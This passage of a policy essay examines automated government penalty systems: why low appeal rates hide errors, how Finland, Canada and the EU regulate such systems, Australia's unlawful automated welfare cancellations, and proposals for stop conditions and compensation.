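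In the policing case, software identifies a heavily tattooed man as a potential hooligan. After someone accuses him of assaulting a rival supporter, he immediately receives the ban. De Bellis concludes that the AI Act prohibits this use because nobody has verified the accusation. Outside the EU, he would have to argue from human rights or due process. Discrimination law would probably not help him, since it rarely protects people with tattoos.

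His warning is the hardest part for the law to handle. He could challenge it in German and Dutch courts, but in China, and often in Austria, he would have to wait for the ban. The warning doesn't directly deprive him of anything, but it can make the next official more willing to believe an accusation against him. The same is true of a fraud flag that stays in a claimant's file after the agency has cleared her.

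### Why few appeals do not prove few errors

An agency that receives few appeals may wrongly conclude that its system works well, because the number of appeals depends on how likely people are to appeal as well as on how many penalties are wrong. Suppose two agencies each issue 100,000 penalties. At the first, 10,000 penalties are wrong and 2% of the people wrongly penalised appeal. At the second, 1,000 are wrong and 20% appeal. Each agency therefore receives 200 justified appeals. If each also receives 180 appeals from people whose penalties were correct, both receive 380 appeals and lose 200 of them, but the first leaves 9,800 wrong penalties in place and the second leaves 800.

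The success rate of about 53% does not distinguish between the agencies either. It covers only people who chose to appeal, and they may have had unusually clear evidence or more time and confidence.

Paying a wrong fine can also be the sensible choice. If an appeal against a €63 speeding fine takes three hours and has a 60% chance of success, it is worth about €38 to the driver, or less than €13 an hour. Discounts for early payment further discourage appeals. Suppose a city halves a €70 parking fine for anyone who pays within 14 days, and a driver loses the discount if she appeals. With a 40% chance of winning, she would pay €42 on average if she appealed, compared with €35 if she paid at once.

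In the British child benefit scheme, people had a strong reason to respond because HMRC had already stopped their payments. Of the cases HMRC had closed by April 2026, excluding those it cleared from wage records, it confirmed that the family was eligible in 49%. These were replies to an enquiry rather than formal appeals, and HMRC had probably relaxed its standard of proof by then. Still, an authority that saw only a handful of formal appeals would have had a very different picture of its errors.

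In Michigan, many people probably never saw the agency's questionnaires, so they did not know they had anything to answer. When the agency reviewed its automated fraud findings, it reversed most of them. Authorities that want to know their error rate therefore have to investigate a sample of people who never complained. This is especially important in the UK, where the relaxed rules of 2025 rely on people to contest automated decisions.

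### Citizens as quality controllers

The legal scholar Riikka Koulu and her colleague Terhi Esko see a deeper problem with relying on complaints. They read all the statements that organisations and others submitted while Finland was drafting its automation law, and concluded that the views of ordinary citizens were conspicuously absent, according to the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*. Authorities had used automated decisions for years without a proper legal basis, and the drafting seemed designed mainly to let them continue. Those who submitted statements hardly expected citizens to understand the technology.

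Yet the same citizens have to discover its mistakes. Koulu and Esko argue that people become responsible for how the whole system works as well as for protecting their own rights. A claimant who does not understand how software reached a decision cannot know when to complain, and she may trust a computer more than she would an official. If complaints fall for these reasons, faults stay hidden and the authority looks more accurate than it is.

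The study examined written comments on a bill, so it cannot show how many Finns accept wrong decisions, but the argument does not depend on that number. When the cleaner spends an afternoon finding her payslip and waiting on the telephone, the agency learns about a fault in its software without paying anyone to look for it. If the agency corrects only her case, the next person whose employer pays late has to do the same work.

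One reply is to apply the result of each successful complaint to everyone with the same problem. Suppose a branch hides a speed sign for two weeks and a camera catches 1,400 drivers. Twelve of them appeal with photographs and win. The authority knows the location and the dates, so it can find the other 1,388 fines in its database, cancel them and refund about €87,000 at €63 each, without waiting for those drivers to appeal. HMRC did something similar when it restored payments to the families it had cleared by checking wage records.

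This requires officials to record why an appeal succeeded, not just that the penalty was cancelled, because a hidden sign affects everyone who passed it, whereas a misread number plate affects only one driver. The law must also let the authority reopen cases after the appeal deadline, and preferably require it to, because an authority with a choice will be tempted to settle quietly with the 12 drivers and keep the rest of the money.

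Automatic correction still depends on someone making the first complaint. An organisation can sometimes complain on behalf of people who would never do so themselves. Civio pursued the BOSCO case through three levels of court, which few applicants for an electricity discount could have afforded, and a class action won compensation for victims of Robodebt. A group may also be able to prove discrimination that a single claimant could not, because the evidence often lies in a pattern across many decisions.

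De Bellis found that access to such challenges varies widely. An association for unemployed people could probably join the welfare case in Spain, but not in France, Germany, the UK or China. In Italy and the Netherlands, it would have to meet conditions about its purpose and interests. She suggests broader standing, like the rights environmental organisations are gradually acquiring.

Collective cases are also slow. Civio complained to the transparency council in November 2018 and won in September 2025. A cleaner who is losing €150 a month cannot wait nearly seven years for an organisation to win on her behalf, so she still needs a letter she can understand and an official who can stop the deductions.

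## Human control over the system as a whole

To stop the software from repeating the €900 error in the cleaner's case, somebody has to change the rule that assigns payments to months. People made that rule long before the case. They translated the benefit law into code, decided how large a discrepancy should trigger a demand, and approved the system for use. While the system runs, other people are supposed to watch for errors and change or stop it if there are too many.

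### What a programmer has to decide

Suppose a statute contains this rule: "A business that fails to submit its waste report within 30 days of the end of the year shall pay €200, or €400 if it has failed before." It looks like a bound decision that needs no judgement. But a programmer cannot write the code until she has answers to questions the statute leaves open:

- Has a business submitted its report when it sends it, or when the authority's server records it?
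- If the thirtieth day is a Sunday, does the deadline move to Monday?
- Is a report with one empty field a failure to submit?
- Does an earlier failure count if it happened 15 years ago under another owner, or if the business is still appealing against the fine?

A bakery, for example, presses "send" at 23:58 on the last day, but the authority's portal is overloaded and records the report at 00:04. The bakery is also contesting a fine from two years earlier. Depending on the programmer's answers, it owes nothing, €200 or €400. An official handling the case could check the portal's fault log and ask a lawyer about the old fine, but the programmer has to decide in advance for every business, including those in situations she hasn't thought of. If she never thinks about portal failures, the program will fine every business whose report they make late.

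Lawyers would call most of these questions matters of interpretation, since a court could hold that only one answer is right. But few businesses will go to court over €200, so the programmer's answer may stand for years. Real discretion also moves to the design stage, as Bovens and Zouridis argued of system-level bureaucracies. An agency exercises it, for instance, when it programs a flat €400 under a statute that allows "up to €400".

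An agency can make these choices easier to check by having a lawyer and an experienced caseworker answer the questions with the programmer. They should record each answer, the reason for it and the section of the law it applies. If a court later rejects an answer, the agency will know which line of code to change and which past fines to reopen.

Setting a threshold is a similar decision, though it looks more technical. Suppose a fraud model scores each claimant out of 100. At a threshold of 80, it flags 2,000 people, 400 of whom have done nothing wrong. At 70, it flags 5,000 people, 2,000 of whom have done nothing wrong. Lowering the threshold therefore means the agency catches 1,400 more breaches but investigates 1,600 more honest people. A data analyst can calculate these numbers, but a senior official who answers to the public should decide whether the trade-off is acceptable.

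### Finland's rules, step by step

Finland has regulated this stage in detail. According to Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen's *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (2025), the Parliamentary Ombudsman and parliament's Constitutional Law Committee found serious problems with the automated decisions authorities were already making, including uncertainty about which civil servants were liable for them. In spring 2023 parliament added a chapter on which cases can be decided automatically to the Administrative Procedure Act. It also added a chapter on how authorities should run their systems to the act on information management in public administration.

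An authority first sorts its cases. Software may decide a case if nothing in it calls for individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. If the waste-report rule were part of Finnish law, software could charge a business that was just late. If the bakery explained that the portal had failed, an official would have to judge the explanation, and software could then calculate the charge and send the letter.

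People must also write the rules in advance. The Finnish law prohibits fully automated decisions by machine learning, so an agency could not train a model on old cases to decide which excuses to accept. Mäntylä and colleagues contrast this with Germany's discretion test, which they read as allowing systems that learn from data.

Before launch, the authority has to document the rules and test the system, then make a formal written decision to put it into use. This decision ensures that automation cannot begin merely because the IT department has finished an update, and it gives an ombudsman or a court a document to examine.

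The authority must establish who is responsible for the process before anything goes wrong. This is important in Finland, where civil servants can be personally liable for mistakes in office. Responsibility was clear when an official signed each decision. With software, it falls on the officials who approved the rules and those who supervise their use.

Once the system is running, the authority must monitor the quality of the system's decisions and correct errors. A person who receives an unfavourable automated decision must generally be able to ask the authority for a free review, and software may not decide that review.

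The main weakness is that the authority itself decides beforehand which cases need individual consideration, and it has a reason to find few of them, since that saves staff time. Documentation allows outsiders to spot a bad choice, but only if they read it.

### Canada's impact levels and the EU's assessment

Canada grades systems by how much harm they could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to most federal institutions and covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including programs that only apply written rules. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says a system is covered even if an officer makes the final decision. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by adding a token human review, as an organisation might try to do under Article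 22 of the GDPR.

Before using a system, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, whose score places the system in one of four levels. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level reflects, among other things, how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed. In the version of the directive in force in 2024, the levels had these consequences:

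| Level | Expected impact | Final decision | Approval needed to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, usually brief and reversible | Software may make it | None |
| II | Moderate, usually short-term and probably reversible | Software may make it | None |
| III | High, often lasting and hard to reverse | A person must make it | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high, often irreversible | A person must make it | The Treasury Board |

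The directive also requires outside experts to review systems above the lowest level, and it requires more staff training as the level rises. If a department buys software, the government must keep the right to access and test it. An assistant deputy minister, or another named person, is responsible for meeting these requirements.

A €200 charge for a late waste report would probably fall into one of the two lower levels, while stopping somebody's only income ought to fall into a higher one. But the department fills in the assessment itself, and might describe four weeks without money as "short-term" even though a tenant could be evicted in that time. In November 2024 the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed requiring departments to approve the assessment as well as complete and publish it. This would make a senior official accountable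 for the score, but that official would still belong to the same department.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using most kinds of high-risk AI. Under the text adopted in 2024, the assessment must describe:

- how, for how long and how often the body will use the system
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what specific harm they could suffer
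- how people will oversee it
- what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The body must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that supervises AI products, and update the assessment if it becomes out of date. The body does not need the regulator's permission to start using the system.

The assessment does not determine whether a person must decide cases, as the Canadian score does. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, Article 27 does not cover systems built on hand-written rules and will not apply before December 2027. But it does require agencies to plan for failure, which many seem not to do until a failure has occurred.

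Canadian departments must update their assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. In the Australian case that follows, the system's functionality and scope stayed the same, but the law changed and the software kept applying the old law.

### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

People who receive unemployment benefits in Australia must usually agree to a job plan, look for work and attend appointments. Since 2018 the government has used the Targeted Compliance Framework to penalise those who do not. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, imposes the financial penalties. For most job seekers, a contracted employment provider sets the tasks and records any failure as a demerit.

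A job seeker enters the "penalty zone" after five demerits if Services Australia considers her capable of meeting her obligations. She loses one week's payment for her first failure there and two weeks' payment for her second. A third failure cancels her payment, and she must wait four weeks and apply again.

Until April 2022, the law required officials to cancel the payment if the job seeker had no reasonable excuse for the third failure. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may". An official who rejected the excuse also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. One example given to parliament was a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

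The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that an official then spoke to the job seeker and decided whether she had an excuse. As soon as the official recorded that she did not, the software cancelled the payment. It offered no way to consider the new question, and the officials did not consider it. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful.

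A person had taken part in each of these cases. DEWR could truthfully have told an auditor that an official always examined the job seeker's excuse, so a general requirement for human involvement might have missed the problem. The Finnish test is better suited to it because it requires an official to have considered everything in the case that needs individual consideration.

The mistake began with ordinary misunderstandings. DEWR's policy staff thought the amendment only reflected existing practice, and assumed the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked. The lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The two agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that it expected no changes to processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

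Routine quality checks did not find the error. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, but those rules had not changed either. Services Australia had a system for identifying decisions that the law did not support, but its staff believed the law supported these decisions.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman considered this too slow and thought DEWR had left job seekers to bear the risk. The agencies made 985 unlawful decisions in about 27 months. If the rate was steady, roughly 350 of them came after the lawyers' warning.

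The decisions affected 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of them, compared with 16% of those using the employment services. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy. The software cancelled the payment of everyone who reached the third penalty, so the lack of discretion at that point cannot explain the 46%, and the disparity must have arisen earlier. But an official considering individual circumstances might have decided not to cancel many of these people's payments.

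Parliament had also tried to prevent this kind of failure. The 2022 act required DEWR's secretary, its most senior official, to issue digital protections covering fairness, transparency and human rights. More than three years later, she had not done so. DEWR said that after the inquiry into Robodebt, a scandal over automated debts, it had waited for the government to develop common rules on automation.

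DEWR accepted all the recommendations in the Ombudsman's first report, according to its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025). A review by the consultancy Deloitte had found that the computer system was unstable and that its logic did not match the policy or the law. That December, DEWR promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that human decision-makers would consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before any payment was reduced or cancelled.

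The secretary announced on 19 October 2026 that cancellation powers would return a week later, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully* (2026). The centre and four other organisations that advise DEWR on the framework objected that it had left important questions unanswered. Wardley's *Payment cancellations hitting local welfare recipients hard its claimed* (2026) reports that members of the Australian Unemployed Workers' Union joined a protest campaign.

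The Antipoverty Centre says the agencies cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year before the pause. This is far more than the Ombudsman's figure of 985, presumably because the Centre's figure includes cancellations under other provisions. If cancellations returned to the higher level and an official spent 20 minutes on each, the work would occupy about 17 full-time staff. The number of staff assigned to these decisions will therefore be a good early sign of whether officials are actually exercising their new discretion.

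### Continuing correction in Shanghai and Denmark

The Australian agencies treated the software as finished. Zuo (2024), in *Automated law enforcement*, argues that people must keep correcting such systems for as long as they run. Zuo interviewed local officials, judges and company employees in Shanghai in April 2021 about China's social credit systems. He studied blacklists and joint sanctions, which use fairly simple technology and do not depend on a credit score. For example, a person who ignores a court judgment about a debt may go on a blacklist, and booking systems will then block her from buying tickets for flights or high-speed trains.

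Zuo found that automation let authorities enforce decisions efficiently on a large scale, but also had harmful effects, including rigidity. Zuo imagines a single mother on a blacklist who needs to fly across the country to see her child in a hospital. The booking system only checks whether her name is on the list.

Another was that automation gave people perverse incentives, which could overload the institutions involved. For example, if adding a name to a blacklist takes almost no effort, an authority may list people for increasingly minor matters and leave other bodies to deal with the complaints.

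Zuo explains the need for correction by describing governance as layers, with laws resting on social norms and code resting on laws. Each layer extends the reach of the one below it but freezes one version of it. When a law or a norm changes, the code stays the same until somebody adjusts it. The Australian software still encoded the law as it stood before April 2022.

The interviewees ran or worked with these systems in one large city. Their accounts are a good source on why staff had to intervene, but they cannot show how many people were treated wrongly under the blacklists.

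Ulrik Roehl and Joep Crompvoets reached a compatible conclusion in *Inside algorithmic bureaucracy* (2023), a study of automated decisions in several areas of Danish administration, including tax and agriculture. They found that the agencies had to combine knowledge of the subject with knowledge of the software, and to keep checking quality after launch. In April 2022, DEWR had both kinds of knowledge, but in different teams, and each team thought the other understood the whole process.

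### Deciding in advance when to stop

Finland, Canada and the EU all require some form of monitoring, but none sets an error rate at which an authority must stop using a system. Without such a limit, managers can always wait for more advice. The Australian agencies had worrying figures long before the Ombudsman's second report. Services Australia rejected 27% of the 18,170 penalty-zone failures it investigated between April 2022 and July 2024. In one quarter of 2024, it found that 51% of the job seekers it assessed were not capable of meeting the requirements in their job plans. The Ombudsman could not establish how DEWR used its figures on overturned decisions.

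With a stop condition, an authority decides before measuring what result would make it stop the system. The most direct measurement is the wrongful-sanction rate, the share of penalties that should not have been imposed. Suppose an authority issues 20,000 penalties a month and has decided to stop the system if more than 2% are wrong. It investigates a random sample of 400, including people who never complained, and finds 16 wrong penalties, or 4%. Allowing for the usual margin of error, the true rate is probably between 2.1% and 5.9%. Even 2.1% is above the limit and would mean 420 wrong penalties a month, so the authority should stop the system.

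The limit on errors should depend on the harm they cause. A city might accept that 1% of its parking fines are wrong if drivers can easily get them cancelled. The same rate would be hard to defend for decisions that can leave people without money for food.

Successful appeals are useful mainly as a warning, because several with the same cause suggest a fault in the system. An authority could decide that if three appeals in a month succeed for the same reason, it will halt penalties of that type and look for everyone else affected. If three appeals from one road succeeded because a sign was hidden, the authority would switch off the camera there but keep issuing speeding fines elsewhere.

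The third condition concerns drift, which occurs when the software no longer matches the law. An authority could let its approval of a system lapse whenever a relevant statute or court ruling changes, unless a lawyer and the system's manager confirm that they have tested it against the new law. In Australia, one invented case would have revealed the mismatch. A tester could have entered a job seeker who missed a morning appointment without an excuse but came that afternoon, tried to let her keep her payment, and found that the software had no option for doing so. Instead, the software kept applying the old law for 818 days.

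The authority should also count how often officials use a new discretion. Officials who are allowed to spare people with no excuse will presumably spare some, so a count of zero after several months suggests that they don't know about the discretion or that the software prevents them from using it.

### Who may stop the system and who pays

In Australia, DEWR's secretary paused the cancellations and later decided to resume them. The Ombudsman could recommend that she wait until the errors were fixed, but could not order her to. Leaving such decisions to the head of a department makes it clear who is responsible, but a warning may have to pass through several layers of management to reach that person.

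Making the system easier to stop than to restart would be safer. For example, the system's manager, the head of the legal team and the head of complaints could each have the power to stop new penalties for 30 days, while restarting would need the approval of a senior official who had not helped to build the system. A nervous manager might sometimes stop a system that was working properly, so the cost of a pause matters. In Australia, that cost would have been small, at roughly A$52,000 a month to continue paying everyone. This estimate assumes about 36 unlawful cancellations a month, the average, and about A$1,445 per person, the average compensation DEWR has paid.

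A pause costs more when an authority issues thousands of fines, but the authority can often send the valid ones later. It should stop only the harmful part of the process, because switching off a whole benefits system over faulty penalties would deprive many more people of money.

Someone also has to check that the pause works. After July 2024, another 45 Australian job seekers lost their payments automatically under a different provision, which DEWR did not pause until late September. In February 2025, Services Australia was still sending letters warning that the next failure could lead to cancellation, and the people who received them had no way of knowing that cancellations were paused.

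DEWR began contacting those affected in June 2025, 11 months after the pause. By 1 December, 604 people had received a total of A$872,964. The average payment was slightly more than four weeks of the lowest benefit rate the Ombudsman quoted, so most of the money probably replaced lost benefits, with little for late fees, debts or distress.

DEWR compensated people only if it concluded that they would have kept their payments had an official used the discretion properly. This has some logic, because people whose payments would have been cancelled anyway lost nothing through the error. But no official had considered the question at the time, and the Ombudsman found it unfair to make people search for evidence about events up to three years earlier to correct the agencies' mistake. Anyone with further losses had to make a separate claim.

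The doubt should count against the authority that caused it. Paying all 964 people the average amount would have cost about A$1.4 million, some A$460,000 more than the compensation DEWR had recommended by December. DEWR could have paid the average amount at once to everyone except those whose records showed that they no longer needed the benefit, and then invited claims for other losses. This would also have saved the staff time spent deciding what an official might have done years earlier.

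Where compensation money comes from can influence how quickly an authority acts next time. If officials had to pay personally, they might hide mistakes. If the money comes from a central fund, the managers who let the error continue lose nothing from their budgets. Charging the programme's own budget gives them a reason to stop the error early, provided the government doesn't let them recover the money by cutting the staff who review cases. In December 2025 the Australian government gave DEWR new funding for compensation.
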